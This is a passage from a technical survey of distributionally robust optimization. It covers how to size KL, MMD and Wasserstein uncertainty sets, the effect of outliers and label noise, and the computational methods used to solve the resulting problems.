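Lam then simulated continuous demand, whose distribution lies outside both balls. Intervals from the small ball still contained the true value in 91.9% of runs with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50. Coverage fell short at 20 observations because the method's guarantee is exact only as $n$ grows, whereas the MMD bound holds at every sample size.

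These guarantees apply to a model fixed in advance. A learner who uses the same data to select the model needs a bound that holds for all candidates together. Lam obtains one by replacing 3.84 with a larger number, the 95% quantile of the largest squared standardized error over all the models. It depends on the number of models and the correlation between their losses. For 100 models with uncorrelated losses, it is about 12, so the radius roughly triples. Lam's theorem also requires the class of losses to be simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold uniformly over the class. Large neural networks do not generally meet this condition.

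Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong avoid the larger radius by bounding the lowest true risk that any candidate can achieve. They show that the minimized worst-case risk with $\rho=2.71$ is an asymptotically exact 95% upper bound on this lowest risk if only one model achieves it. The selected model's own risk is somewhat higher. Duchi and Namkoong's result in the section on reweighting does bound the selected model's risk when losses are bounded, but with an extra term of order $1/n$.

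Zeng and Lam cite work showing that a KL ball is also the best possible choice in one sense. It gives the smallest upper bound on the risk among data-driven methods whose probability of underestimating the risk falls at a given exponential rate as data accumulate.

### Wasserstein balls can be smaller too

The same reasoning lets Wasserstein sets avoid the $n^{-1/d}$ rate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier survey, notes that a performance guarantee does not require coverage, though coverage is sufficient, and that the smallest adequate radius often shrinks much faster. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the first such guarantee for general losses at finite sample sizes. The argument uses the variation of the loss, measured by its Lipschitz or gradient norm, and does not need the ball to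 contain $P$. It does need an assumption about the population that, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, implies tails about as light as a Gaussian's.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) instead proposes using the smallest ball that contains, with the desired probability, some distribution for which the true best parameter is optimal. In linear regression, the true coefficients are optimal for a distribution if their prediction errors are uncorrelated with the inputs under it.

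Such a ball can be much smaller, for example when estimating a mean. Under squared error, the true mean is the optimal estimate for any distribution that has that mean. The smallest change that gives the sample the true mean is to shift every point by the same vector, so the required radius is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. For 1,000 points in the ten-dimensional cube, that distance is typically 0.029, whereas a ball that contains the population needs a radius of at least 0.41. The distance shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension. However, the smaller ball gives a weaker guarantee. It makes the true parameter a plausible choice but does not ensure that the worst-case risk exceeds the true risk of the model the learner selects.

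According to Kuhn and colleagues, DRO behaves like ERM in large samples if the Wasserstein radius shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. At exactly $n^{-1/2}$ the penalty is comparable with the sampling noise, and at slower rates it dominates. The coverage radius in ten dimensions shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, so a learner who adopts it will regularize far more than sampling error justifies. Even $n^{-1/2}$ can be too slow. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) reports that, for estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix, the radius with the lowest expected error shrinks as $1/n$.

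Other sets can therefore also achieve the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. MMD's guarantee is distinctive because it holds for every sample size, population and model, with a radius the learner can compute from a one-line formula.

### A smaller MMD radius from the bootstrap

A bound that holds for every population is usually larger than necessary for any particular one. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between a sample of $n$ examples and its population averages $(1-c)/n$, where $c$ is the average similarity of two independent examples. With $c=0.6$ and $n=100$, a typical MMD is about 0.063, while the 95% confidence bound for every population is 0.345.

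In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022) instead estimate the radius from the data. They draw $n$ examples from the training set with replacement and compute the MMD between this resample and the training set. They repeat this many times and use the 95% quantile of the results as the radius. All the kernel values come from one matrix, so each repetition takes little compute.

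For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 resamples, their bootstrap algorithm returned a squared MMD of 0.013. The radius in the dual is the square root of this, 0.114, which is a third of the value from the bound. Using 0.013 itself as the radius would make the ball almost nine times too small. An estimate from 10,000 fresh draws from the population gave an MMD of 0.10, so the bootstrap ball contained the population in this example.

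The bootstrap has no finite-sample guarantee, because it reproduces the distribution of the error only as $n$ grows. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, still use it in simulations of a vehicle avoiding others on a road, because they find the finite-sample bound too conservative. The bound they quote is also for an unweighted sample, whereas their ball is centered on a prediction that weights past trajectories by their relevance to the current situation.

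### Fitting the set to the losses

The learner needs only the expected losses to be accurate, so another option is to use the targeted integral probability metrics from the section on penalties. Under every distribution in the resulting set, each candidate model's expected loss exceeds its training average by at most $\varepsilon$. The set also limits the second moment of the data.

An example from the paper shows the benefit when the loss is $|\theta_1-x_1|+b\,|\theta_2-x_2|$ with a large $b$. Changing the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ may require moving a lot of mass, but it doesn't change any model's expected loss if each variable keeps its own distribution. Moving all the mass a short way along $x_2$ is a small change in Wasserstein distance, but it can change the expected loss by $b$ times the distance moved. The targeted set limits such shifts along $x_2$ without restricting changes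 that affect only the correlation.

To choose $\varepsilon$, one starts with a bound on the sampling error of a single model's average loss, then extends it to all models by covering the parameter space with a fine grid. For losses with Gaussian-like tails and $p$ parameters, the radius is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The rate does not depend on the dimension of the data, and with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the sampling error of one model. The first step can use any suitable bound, so the method extends to heavier tails, missing data and dependent observations. For a Markov chain, the paper's bound contains a factor $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures the dependence between successive observations. At $\lambda=0.9$, the learner needs 19 times as much data as with independent observations to get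 the same bound for a single model.

The radius now depends on the number of parameters instead of the number of features. The paper's examples are inventory problems and regressions with few parameters. For a network with more parameters than training examples, this radius would be too large to be useful. The penalty may also be the same for every model. This happens if the adversary can raise each model's expected loss by the full $\varepsilon$, and DRO then selects the ERM solution.

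### Shift at deployment

None of these radii is meant for a population that changes. If deployment data come from $P'$ instead of $P$, the ball has to reach $P'$. MMD and the Wasserstein distance obey the triangle inequality, so

$$D(P',\hat P)\le D(P',P)+D(P,\hat P).$$

Sampling theory bounds only the last term. In the earlier example, a 5% group that is completely dissimilar to the rest of the data doubles its share, which is a shift with an MMD of 0.071. A learner with 1,000 examples needs a radius of at most $0.071+0.109=0.18$. With a million examples the radius falls to 0.074, and more data cannot bring it below 0.071.

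A ball calibrated for sampling error protects less against such a shift as the sample grows. With 1,000 examples, a χ² ball of radius $3.84/n$ allows the group's share to grow from 5% to 6.4%, and with 100,000 examples only to 5.1%. The MMD coverage radius allows 12.7% and 5.8%, respectively. The MMD figures are larger because the radius comes from a conservative bound, and the allowed increase shrinks at the same rate as for the χ² ball.

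For a χ² ball, the distribution to cover is again a reweighting of the sample. Weighting each training example by the density ratio of $P'$ to $P$ gives an average loss close to the deployment risk, and in large samples the χ²-divergence of these weights from equal weights approaches $\chi^2(P',P)$. A radius slightly above $\chi^2(P',P)$ is therefore enough, provided that $P'$ puts no mass where $P$ has none.

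If the learner has some data from the deployment population, it can estimate the distance. For MMD this takes only the kernel averages of the first section, and the error again shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. If the kernel compares labels, the deployment data must be labelled. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses deployment data both to correct the nominal distribution and to set the radius. One part of the radius covers the error that remains after the correction, and another covers the error from representing the prediction by finitely many scenarios. Both parts vanish as the calibration sample and the number of scenarios grow, so the set shrinks around the deployment population instead of staying large enough to reach it from the original population.

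*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also learns both the centre and the radius. It calibrates the radius on held-out cases with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to set a margin for new ones. The guarantee holds on average over cases and relies on new cases resembling the held-out ones, so it does not cover a shift absent from the calibration data.

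Without deployment data, the radius can come from domain knowledge. A company that expects children to make up at most 20% of its users, up from 5%, can convert that into a χ² radius of 0.47, or an MMD radius of 0.21 if the two groups are completely dissimilar under the kernel. The common alternative is to try several radii on validation data, but those data have to contain the shift. Choosing the radius by average loss on held-out data from the training population favours one that suits sampling error, which is usually much smaller than the radius needed to cover the shift. Validation on the worst group, or on data from a later year or another site, is a better test of performance under the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that a radius chosen heuristically no longer carries the high-probability guarantee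 that the set contains the true distribution.

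## What do outliers in the training data do to each set?

Outliers can enter before training or after deployment, and the two cases call for different remedies. If someone types wrong labels into the training data, the nominal distribution is wrong and the learner builds the uncertainty set around the wrong centre. If a freak event occurs after deployment, the training data may be faultless, but the set has to be large enough to include the event. Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964 describes both cases with the same mixture, in which a fraction $\eta$ of the mass comes from an arbitrary distribution $R$:

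$$P_\eta=(1-\eta)P+\eta R.$$

When the training data are contaminated, the learner has a sample from $P_\eta$ and wants a model that performs well on $P$. When the contamination occurs at deployment, the two distributions are reversed. Training against an adversary that adds probability mass to high-loss points helps with contamination at deployment, but it usually makes contaminated training data more harmful.

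### Wrong labels attract the adversary

In an f-divergence ball, the worst-case weights rise with the loss, and mislabelled examples tend to have the highest losses. The gap in loss between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples grows as the classifier improves. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy loss is 0.01 when the recorded label is right and 4.6 when the label has been flipped.

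Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and the learner sizes each set to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of the data, as in the section on groups. ERM gives the mislabelled examples 1% of the weight. The table shows how much weight an adversary can give them by reweighting the data.

| Set | Limit | Possible weight on the mislabelled 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | ratio ≤ 20 | 20% |
| χ² | 19 | 44% |
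| KL | 3.0 | 77% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 1.34 | at least 96% |

All four sets also contain the clean data. Deleting the mislabelled examples and scaling up the others gives a distribution whose χ²-divergence from the training data is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is only 0.010 here. The worst-case risk is therefore still an upper bound on the average loss over the clean data, but the bound can be very loose because the adversary gains more by keeping the bad labels.

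DRO amplifies data errors that raise a model's loss but dampens those that lower it. For example, if a misplaced decimal point inflates a stock's return in one record, the adversary reduces the weight of that record for any portfolio that holds the stock.

### Trimming the highest losses

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) traced the poor results of DRO on real data to this sensitivity. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. CVaR and χ² DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimizer was working.

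Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch. After five rounds they had deleted 1,000 cases, and both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM performed only slightly worse, but DRO became much worse again.

The label-flipping test is the more convincing of the two. Reoffending is hard to predict, and many of the 1,000 deleted cases may have been correct records of people who did something unexpected. Deleting the hardest fifth of the data would help any method that concentrates on hard cases, whether or not the deleted cases were errors.

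The size of the χ² ball may also have contributed to the instability. Zhai and colleagues use the same radius formula as Hashimoto and colleagues, which gives a radius of 361 for a group that makes up 5% of the data, when 19 is enough. Putting all the weight on 1% of the data requires a radius of only 99, so at 361 the adversary could ignore every correctly labelled example. This cannot explain the instability of CVaR, whose uncertainty set is no larger than it needs to be.

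Their remedy, DORO, deletes suspicious data before the adversary moves. The learner chooses a fraction $\tau$ to discard and minimizes

$$\inf_{P'}\left\{\mathcal R_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\theta;P')\;:\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\tau)P'+\tau R'\text{ for some }R'\right\},$$

where $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\theta;P')$ is the worst-case risk over a ball around $P'$. For a given model, the best $P'$ keeps the $1-\tau$ of the data with the lowest losses. In practice the algorithm sorts the losses in each training batch, drops the highest ones, and takes a gradient step on the usual DRO dual for the rest. With $\tau=1\%$, $\alpha=5\%$ and a batch of 1,000, CVaR-DORO drops the ten highest losses and averages roughly the next fifty. The deletion follows the current model, so an example dropped early in training can return later.

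If $\tau$ is at least the true share of outliers, the clean distribution is a permitted choice of $P'$. The DORO risk is then at most the DRO risk on clean data, so a low DORO risk no longer ensures good performance. Zhai and colleagues prove separate guarantees. In their experiments on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, DORO improved both the accuracy and stability of DRO.

Trimming by loss can remove a small group that the model predicts poorly, because that group also has high losses. Discarding 1% of the Waterbirds training data would remove 47 images, and all 47 could come from the 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the losses cannot tell a rare group from a set of typing errors. The learner has to assume that real groups are larger than the share of outliers, or use other information.

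*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses both problems for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death or equipment failure. A patient who lives ten years longer than predicted may belong to a small group that responds well to treatment, or may have a wrong date on file. In the paper's simulation, whose group proportions match the speech example, the smaller group becomes more common at deployment, so a method that discarded it as noise would do badly there.

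### What a bounded kernel limits

MMD with a bounded kernel has an advantage when the training data contain outliers. Suppose a clerk enters one of 100 measurements as 1,000 when the true value is near zero. The sample mean moves by about 10, and the empirical distribution moves by the same amount in 1-Wasserstein distance. With a Gaussian kernel, the mean embedding moves by at most $\sqrt2/100\approx0.014$, however large the error. For a contaminated fraction $\eta$, the bound is $\sqrt2\,\eta$, the same as for contamination at deployment.

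An MMD ball can therefore reach the clean distribution with a predictable increase in radius, 0.14 for 10% contamination and 0.28 for 20%, wherever the outliers lie. But the adversary can use the extra radius in any direction. The clean distribution $P$ and the mixture $(1-2\eta)P+2\eta R$, which has twice the contamination, are the same distance from the contaminated centre $P_\eta$. Any MMD ball centred at $P_\eta$ that contains one also contains the other, and the adversary prefers the second whenever the outliers have higher losses. The same symmetry holds for Wasserstein distance.

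The average loss at the centre is not protected from outliers either. With squared error, the clerk's mistake adds about 10,000 to the average loss of a model that predicts zero, even before the adversary changes the distribution. As the radius goes to zero, MMD DRO on a bounded domain becomes ERM on data that still contains the outliers. To benefit from the bounded kernel, the learner must also use it to choose the centre.

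### An MMD ball around a robust prediction

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, use a Bayesian method that assumes a parametric family of distributions, such as Gaussians with an unknown mean, though this family may be wrong. Earlier Bayesian versions of DRO fit such a family by the standard likelihood-based method and use KL to define the set. For a Gaussian, the log-likelihood penalizes the squared distance from the mean to each data point, so a few distant points can pull the fit towards them.

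The new method builds its centre in three steps:

1. Draw random weights for the training examples, to represent uncertainty about the true distribution. The learner can also mix in prior beliefs, although the experiments do not.
2. Find the member of the family with the smallest MMD from the reweighted data.
3. Repeat this many times and average the fitted distributions.

The uncertainty set is an MMD ball around that average. Distant outliers have little influence on the fit because their similarity to any distribution near the main body of data is almost zero, and moving the distribution slightly towards them hardly changes that similarity.

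Dellaporta and colleagues give an example with a Gaussian model and data containing 20% outliers, comparing the true distribution with a false one whose mean is too high. The KL divergence from the standard Bayesian prediction is 0.38 for the true distribution and 0.18 for the false one, so any KL ball around that prediction that contains the true distribution also contains the false one. The MMDs from the robust prediction are 0.55 for the true distribution and 0.65 for the false one, so a ball with a radius between those values contains only the true distribution of the two. However, a radius of 0.55 is large, since with a Gaussian kernel it lets the adversary move 39% of the mass anywhere.

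Unlike the illustration, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the robust centre to the raw data. For a kernel bounded by 1, the clean distribution lies within $4\eta$ plus a sampling term of the robust centre, with high probability. By the triangle inequality, the clean distribution also lies within $2\eta$ plus a sampling term of the raw data. The theorem's bound has to allow for outliers close to the real data, which are hard to recognise, but the method's advantage comes from outliers that are far away.

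The sampling term is also very large in small samples. At 95% confidence, the formula in their proof puts it at 2.1 for 20 observations and 0.97 for 100, even if the model family is correct. MMD under a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1.41, so with 20 observations the ball needed for the guarantee contains every distribution. In the journal version, *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification*, Dellaporta, O’Hara and Damoulas (2026) concede that the theoretical radius can be too conservative and suggest using cross-validation or the bootstrap instead.

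### Results for and against the robust centre

The first experiments are newsvendor problems, in which a shop pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. Each of 100 runs used 20 observations of past demand. Dellaporta and colleagues compared their set with three KL-based Bayesian methods and with a plain MMD ball around the data. They contaminated 0%, 10% or 20% of the training distribution and tested on clean demand.

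In one version, clean demand has mean 25 and standard deviation 5, and the outliers have mean 75. The best order for clean demand works out to 28 units. With 20% contamination, a Gaussian centre fitted in the standard way has a mean near 35, the average of the recorded data, and leads to an order of about 38. Minimizing average cost on a large contaminated sample gives about 32, because the best order is a quantile of demand, which is fairly insensitive to how far away the outliers lie. Much of the error in the order therefore comes from the parametric fit, which a plain MMD ball around the data avoids.

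Without contamination, two of the KL-based methods did better than both MMD methods. With 10% or 20% contamination, the robust set gave the best trade-off between the mean and the variance of the cost. The same pattern held when clean demand was exponential with mean 20 and the outliers lay near 100.

A second test used clean data and a wrong model. Demand was near 10 half the time and near 60 the other half, but the Bayesian methods assumed a single Gaussian peak. The standard fit settled between the two peaks, where there was almost no demand, so the KL-based methods needed very large radii. The robust method did better because its repeated fits found both peaks. But the plain MMD ball had a slightly lower mean cost at most radii below 1, and in a version with five products, both the mean and the variance of its cost were lower. This makes sense because the plain ball does not use the Gaussian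 model, and the data had no outliers for the robust fit to remove.

In the portfolio experiment, the learner divided a fixed sum among five assets to maximize the return. It had 100 observations, with contamination in three of the assets. Contamination left the robust set's performance unchanged and hurt all the other methods. At 10% contamination, the plain MMD ball performed clearly worse than the robust set at radii below 0.2 and about the same at larger radii. That threshold is plausible, since 10% contamination moves the mean embedding by at most 0.14 and sampling error moves it further. At 20% contamination, the gap at small radii was wider.

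These experiments support the robust centre more clearly than MMD as the distance. The robust set and the plain MMD ball differ only in their centres, so comparing them isolates the effect of the centre. The experiments don't include a KL ball around the robust prediction, which would have tested the choice of distance. All the data are simulated, and the plots compare each method over a range of radii, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

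### Sets for contamination at deployment

For clean training data and a contaminated future, Chen and colleagues use Huber's mixtures themselves as the uncertainty set. If the adversary may put a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass anywhere in a bounded region $B$, the worst-case risk is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_{P_B}[\ell]+\varepsilon\sup_{x\in B}\ell(x),$$

where $P_B$ is the centre restricted to $B$. With an average loss of 0.5, a largest loss of 4 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 0.85. The region is the ellipsoid or box that they calibrate on held-out data, and it keeps the second term finite.

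A CVaR adversary only deletes low-loss data, which scales up the weight of everything else. A total variation adversary can delete the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with the lowest losses and move that mass to the worst point. DORO deletes the highest-loss data before its adversary reweights the rest.

Chen and colleagues also bound the true risk at deployment. The bound has the same two terms, with a larger $\varepsilon$ if the centre is inaccurate, plus a third term for data outside the region. If 5% of the mass lies outside, the third term is at most 0.22 times the root mean square loss. The learner minimizes only the first two terms, since the third depends on the unknown deployment distribution. The learner also can't tell from training data how much contamination to expect, so in their experiments on real data they choose $\varepsilon$ by validation.

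The newsvendor test had five products with heavy-tailed demand, 2,000 training samples, and demand surges in up to 20% of the test data. Each method's score was the average of the mean and the standard deviation of its cost. With surges, the contamination set did better than the KL methods and a Wasserstein method designed for outliers. Without surges, it was too cautious at large $\varepsilon$, though its best score was close to the best of the other methods.

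In a test on California house prices, linear models were trained on the eastern half of the data and tested on the westernmost fifth. The mean absolute error was \$107,000 for the contamination set, \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, \$127,000 for ERM and \$130,000 for CVaR. The average of the worst 2% of errors was also lower for the contamination set, at \$239,000 compared with \$265,000 for Wasserstein DRO. The contamination set was centred on a fitted statistical model and the other methods used the raw data, so the choice of distance may not explain all of the improvement.

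The third test ran Group DRO on contaminated CivilComments data, with 16 groups and a linear classifier on simple text features. The table gives accuracy in per cent over 20 runs.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| χ² | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO on data inside the region | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Group DRO with contamination | 82.8 | 51.6 |

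Restricting the data to the region made almost no difference, so the gain came from the contamination term. This is a little surprising, since the region ignores labels and so leaves mislabelled comments in the training data, and a term that targets the largest loss might be expected to emphasize them. All the figures are far below those in the earlier CivilComments table, where the methods used stronger text representations.

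None of these three tests includes an MMD set, and the case against MMD is theoretical. The worst-case risk of an unbounded loss is infinite, as described earlier, but software can miss this if it checks only a finite list of candidate points. With the newsvendor costs above, the highest cost over the sampled demands is at least 2.2 times their range, whatever the order quantity. That range grows without limit as the software samples more points from an unbounded distribution.

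The objection also applies to the robust Bayesian experiments, where the newsvendor cost and demand are both unbounded. The program returned finite answers because it checked 200 points, and the protection it gave depended on where those points lay. Chen and colleagues object to KL because its balls stop growing at a finite radius and it is sensitive to extreme scenarios, the two problems already described for their newsvendor simulation.

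The contamination set needs much more data than the robust Bayesian method. Certifying a region that holds 95% of the population, at 95% confidence, takes at least 738 held-out examples. The contamination set also relies on clean training data. If 10% of the training distribution were outliers, a region that held 95% of it would include at least half of the outliers. Chen and colleagues propose sets with separate allowances for contamination in training and at deployment, but leave them to future work.

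## How are the problems solved, and what does it cost?

The newsvendor program that checked 200 possible demands solved a finite version of the exact MMD dual. The exact dual requires a constant $f_0$ and an RKHS function $f$ whose sum is at least the loss at every point in the domain, but a computer can check only finitely many points. An f-divergence set around the training data avoids this problem because the adversary chooses only one weight per example. This explains most of the difference in computation between the two families.

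### The sampled convex program

Zhu and colleagues replace the domain with a list of check points and solve the problem as follows:

1. Choose check points $z_1,\dots,z_M$ in the domain.
2. Compute the kernel matrix $K$ of all $n+M$ training examples and check points.
3. Write $f$ as a weighted sum of kernel bumps at these points. With weights $a$, the values of $f$ at the points are $Ka$ and its norm is $\sqrt{a^\top Ka}$.
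4. Give a convex solver the problem
$$\min_{\theta,f_0,a}\;f_0+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(x_i)+\varepsilon\sqrt{a^\top Ka}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\ell(\theta,z_j)\le f_0+f(z_j),\;\;j=1,\dots,M.$$

The expansion in step 3 loses no generality, because any part of $f$ orthogonal to the bumps adds to the norm without changing any of the values in the program. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$.

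Including the training examples among the check points is wise because, if no mixture of check points lies within $\varepsilon$ of the data, the adversary has no permitted choice and the program's minimum is minus infinity.

The size of the kernel matrix limits how large a problem can be solved. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 check points, the matrix has 4 million entries. With 50,000 of each, it has 10 billion, which take 80 gigabytes in double precision. The time to solve a dense linear system grows with the cube of the number of points, so the larger problem takes 125,000 times as long. Zhu and colleagues used general-purpose solvers for a least-squares problem with ten data points.

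This adversary can put mass only on the check points, so it is weaker than the one in the duality theorem, and the computed worst-case risk can be too low. Let $v$ be the largest amount by which the loss exceeds $f_0+f$ anywhere in the domain. Raising $f_0$ by $v$ satisfies the constraint everywhere, so the true worst-case risk lies between the computed value and that value plus $v$.

If the check points on an interval are a distance $s$ apart, $v$ is at most $Ls/2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\ell-f$, so a fine grid solves the problem in one dimension. But a grid with ten check points per axis has a million points in six dimensions and $10^{784}$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

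Zhu and colleagues suggest several substitutes for a grid, including random points, mixtures of training examples and slightly perturbed training examples. These check points do not need correct labels, unlike the extra examples in data augmentation, because the learner does not minimize the average loss on them.

For a fixed model, one can also search for the worst distribution by moving the training examples within the MMD limit. This needs no check points, but the search is no longer convex with a Gaussian kernel. It too can only underestimate the worst-case risk.

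### A stochastic method for neural networks

To handle larger problems, Zhu and colleagues replace the constraint at every point with a constraint on the average violation,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\nu}\left[(\ell(\theta,z)-f_0-f(z))_+\right]\le0,$$

where $\nu$ is a distribution that gives positive probability to every open part of the domain. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero, so for a continuous loss this is equivalent to the original constraint.

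They also replace the kernel expansion with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$, the frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$. The function $f$ is then a weighted sum of a fixed number of waves, so memory use no longer grows with the number of examples. The norm of $f$ is approximately the length of the weight vector $w$.

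Each step of their method, stochastic functional gradient DRO, has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a fresh set of check points.
2. Compute the features of both, and the model's loss at the check points.
3. Estimate the average violation.
4. If the violation is above a tolerance, change $\theta$, $f_0$ and $w$ to reduce it. Otherwise change $f_0$ and $w$ to reduce $f_0$ plus the average of $f$ over the batch plus $\varepsilon\|w\|$.

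The rule in part 4 comes from Guanghui Lan and Zhiqiang Zhou, but other rules for constrained stochastic problems would also work. The model's parameters appear only in the constraint, so they change only on steps that reduce its violation.

In their test on handwritten digits, Zhu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using 500 features and 3,000 uniformly drawn check points per step. The tolerance and step size shrank as $1/\sqrt k$ at step $k$. Evaluating the loss 3,000 times per step is practical for a network this small, but it takes about 23 times as much work as an ordinary batch of 128.

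Drawing check points uniformly is also a poor way to find the worst images. Suppose the loss rises linearly as each pixel moves in its harmful direction, with the same slope for all 784 pixels, and each pixel may move by up to 0.5. The largest possible rise is then 392 times the slope. The largest rise among 3,000 uniform draws is about 29 times the slope, or 7% of the maximum, and 30 million draws raise this to about 11%. The measured violation can therefore be small while a large one remains. Zhu and colleagues did not tune the distribution of the check points and note that doing so might improve the results.

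The features introduce a separate error. With 500 features, MMD compares only 500 averages, so it is zero for some pairs of different distributions whose MMD under the exact Gaussian kernel is positive.

A simpler variant drops the constraint and adds its average violation, multiplied by a large number, to the objective. Ordinary gradient methods can then minimize the sum. In the least-squares experiment, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between this variant and the constrained program.

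Recent applications have kept the problems modest in size. Rahaman and colleagues impose a set of constraints for every sampled trajectory in their motion planner, so the problem the vehicle has to solve grows with the number of trajectories. In the 2026 work on examples that are themselves collections, Chen and colleagues report that one pass through the training data takes 14.2 minutes with a KL set and 18.7 minutes with an MMD set. This increase of about a third is moderate, but one task is little evidence of how computing time grows with the size of the network.

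### Kernel mirror prox

Instead of drawing check points from a fixed distribution, one can let the adversary's distribution move towards the violations. Dvurechensky and Zhu (2023), in *Kernel mirror prox and RKHS gradient flow for mixed functional Nash equilibrium*, write the MMD problem as a game with the payoff

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell-f]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(x_i)+\varepsilon\langle h,f\rangle.$$

The learner chooses $\theta$ and $f$ to lower the payoff. The adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ and an RKHS function $h$ of norm at most 1 to raise it. The best $h$ makes the last term equal to $\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, so $h$ replaces a norm that has no derivative at zero. With step size $\gamma$, one iteration does the following:

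1. Move $\theta$ against the average gradient of the loss under $Q$.
2. Replace $f$ with $f-\gamma(\mu_{\hat P}+\varepsilon h-\mu_Q)$. This adds bumps where $Q$ has mass and subtracts bumps at the training examples.
3. Multiply the density of $Q$ by $e^{\gamma(\ell-f)}$ and rescale it to integrate to one, which moves mass to places where the loss is high compared with $f$.
4. Replace $h$ with $h+\gamma\varepsilon f$, and shrink it to norm 1 if it is longer.
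5. Treat the result as a trial. Return to the starting point and repeat steps 1 to 4 with the derivatives computed at the trial point.

The output is the average of the trial points. A stochastic version estimates the averages in steps 1 and 2 from samples. (In the printed formula for the sampled version of step 2, the kernel at the sample from $Q$ has a plus sign where the exact derivative requires a minus.)

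Dvurechensky and Zhu measure progress by the duality gap, the difference between what the adversary could achieve against the learner's average choice and what the learner could achieve against the adversary's average choice. After $T$ iterations the gap is of order $1/T$ with exact derivatives and $1/\sqrt T$ with sampled ones, so reducing it tenfold takes ten or a hundred times as many iterations, respectively. The proof of these rates assumes a bounded kernel and a loss that is convex in $\theta$, with gradients that are bounded and change at a limited rate. The method can still run on a nonconvex loss, but without the guarantee.

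The guarantee covers only adversaries whose distributions have spread-out densities. The constant in the rate includes the KL divergence of the adversary's possible distributions from the starting one, and this is infinite for a distribution concentrated on a few points, as worst-case distributions often are.

The other obstacle is drawing samples from $Q$. After $k$ iterations, its density is the starting density multiplied by

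$$\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\ell(\theta_i,x)-f_i(x)\right]\Big).$$

The functions $f_i$ add up to a single RKHS function, but a network's losses at different parameters do not combine in this way, so evaluating the density exactly would require every earlier copy of the network. Dvurechensky and Zhu propose approximate samplers, such as a cloud of moving particles or random walks that drift towards high density, and leave an implementation to future work. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) is also about *gradient flow* methods of this kind.

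### Penalizing the norm instead

The norm bound, average loss plus $\varepsilon\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$, requires no check points or adversary. It is practical if the loss is a known combination of kernel bumps, but it can still take a lot of computation. If the model $g$ is a sum of $n$ Gaussian bumps, Staib and Jegelka's regularizer depends on the norm of $g^2$. Multiplying out the square gives $n^2$ narrower bumps. Without a shortcut, computing the squared norm then means summing $n^4$ terms, or a trillion when $n = 1{,}000$.

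A neural network does not give such an expansion. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, usually have losses with kinks. Every function in a Gaussian RKHS is infinitely differentiable, so a loss with kinks has an infinite norm, which is useless as a penalty. A smooth activation removes the kinks but does not ensure a finite norm.

One could instead use the closed-form penalty for reweighting, which involves only the losses in a batch and the inverse of their kernel matrix. Inverting the matrix for 256 examples takes little time. But most eigenvalues of such a matrix are usually close to zero, so its inverse magnifies small differences between the losses of similar examples. The standard repair adds a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which changes the uncertainty set as well. The constraint becomes

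$$\mathrm{MMD}^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\chi^2\le\varepsilon^2,$$

with $n$ now the batch size, so the adversary can no longer make large changes between near-duplicates for free.

Another option is to choose test functions that make the problem easier to solve. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, this choice gives, for suitable losses, a finite convex program that standard solvers can handle.

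### Exact weights by sorting

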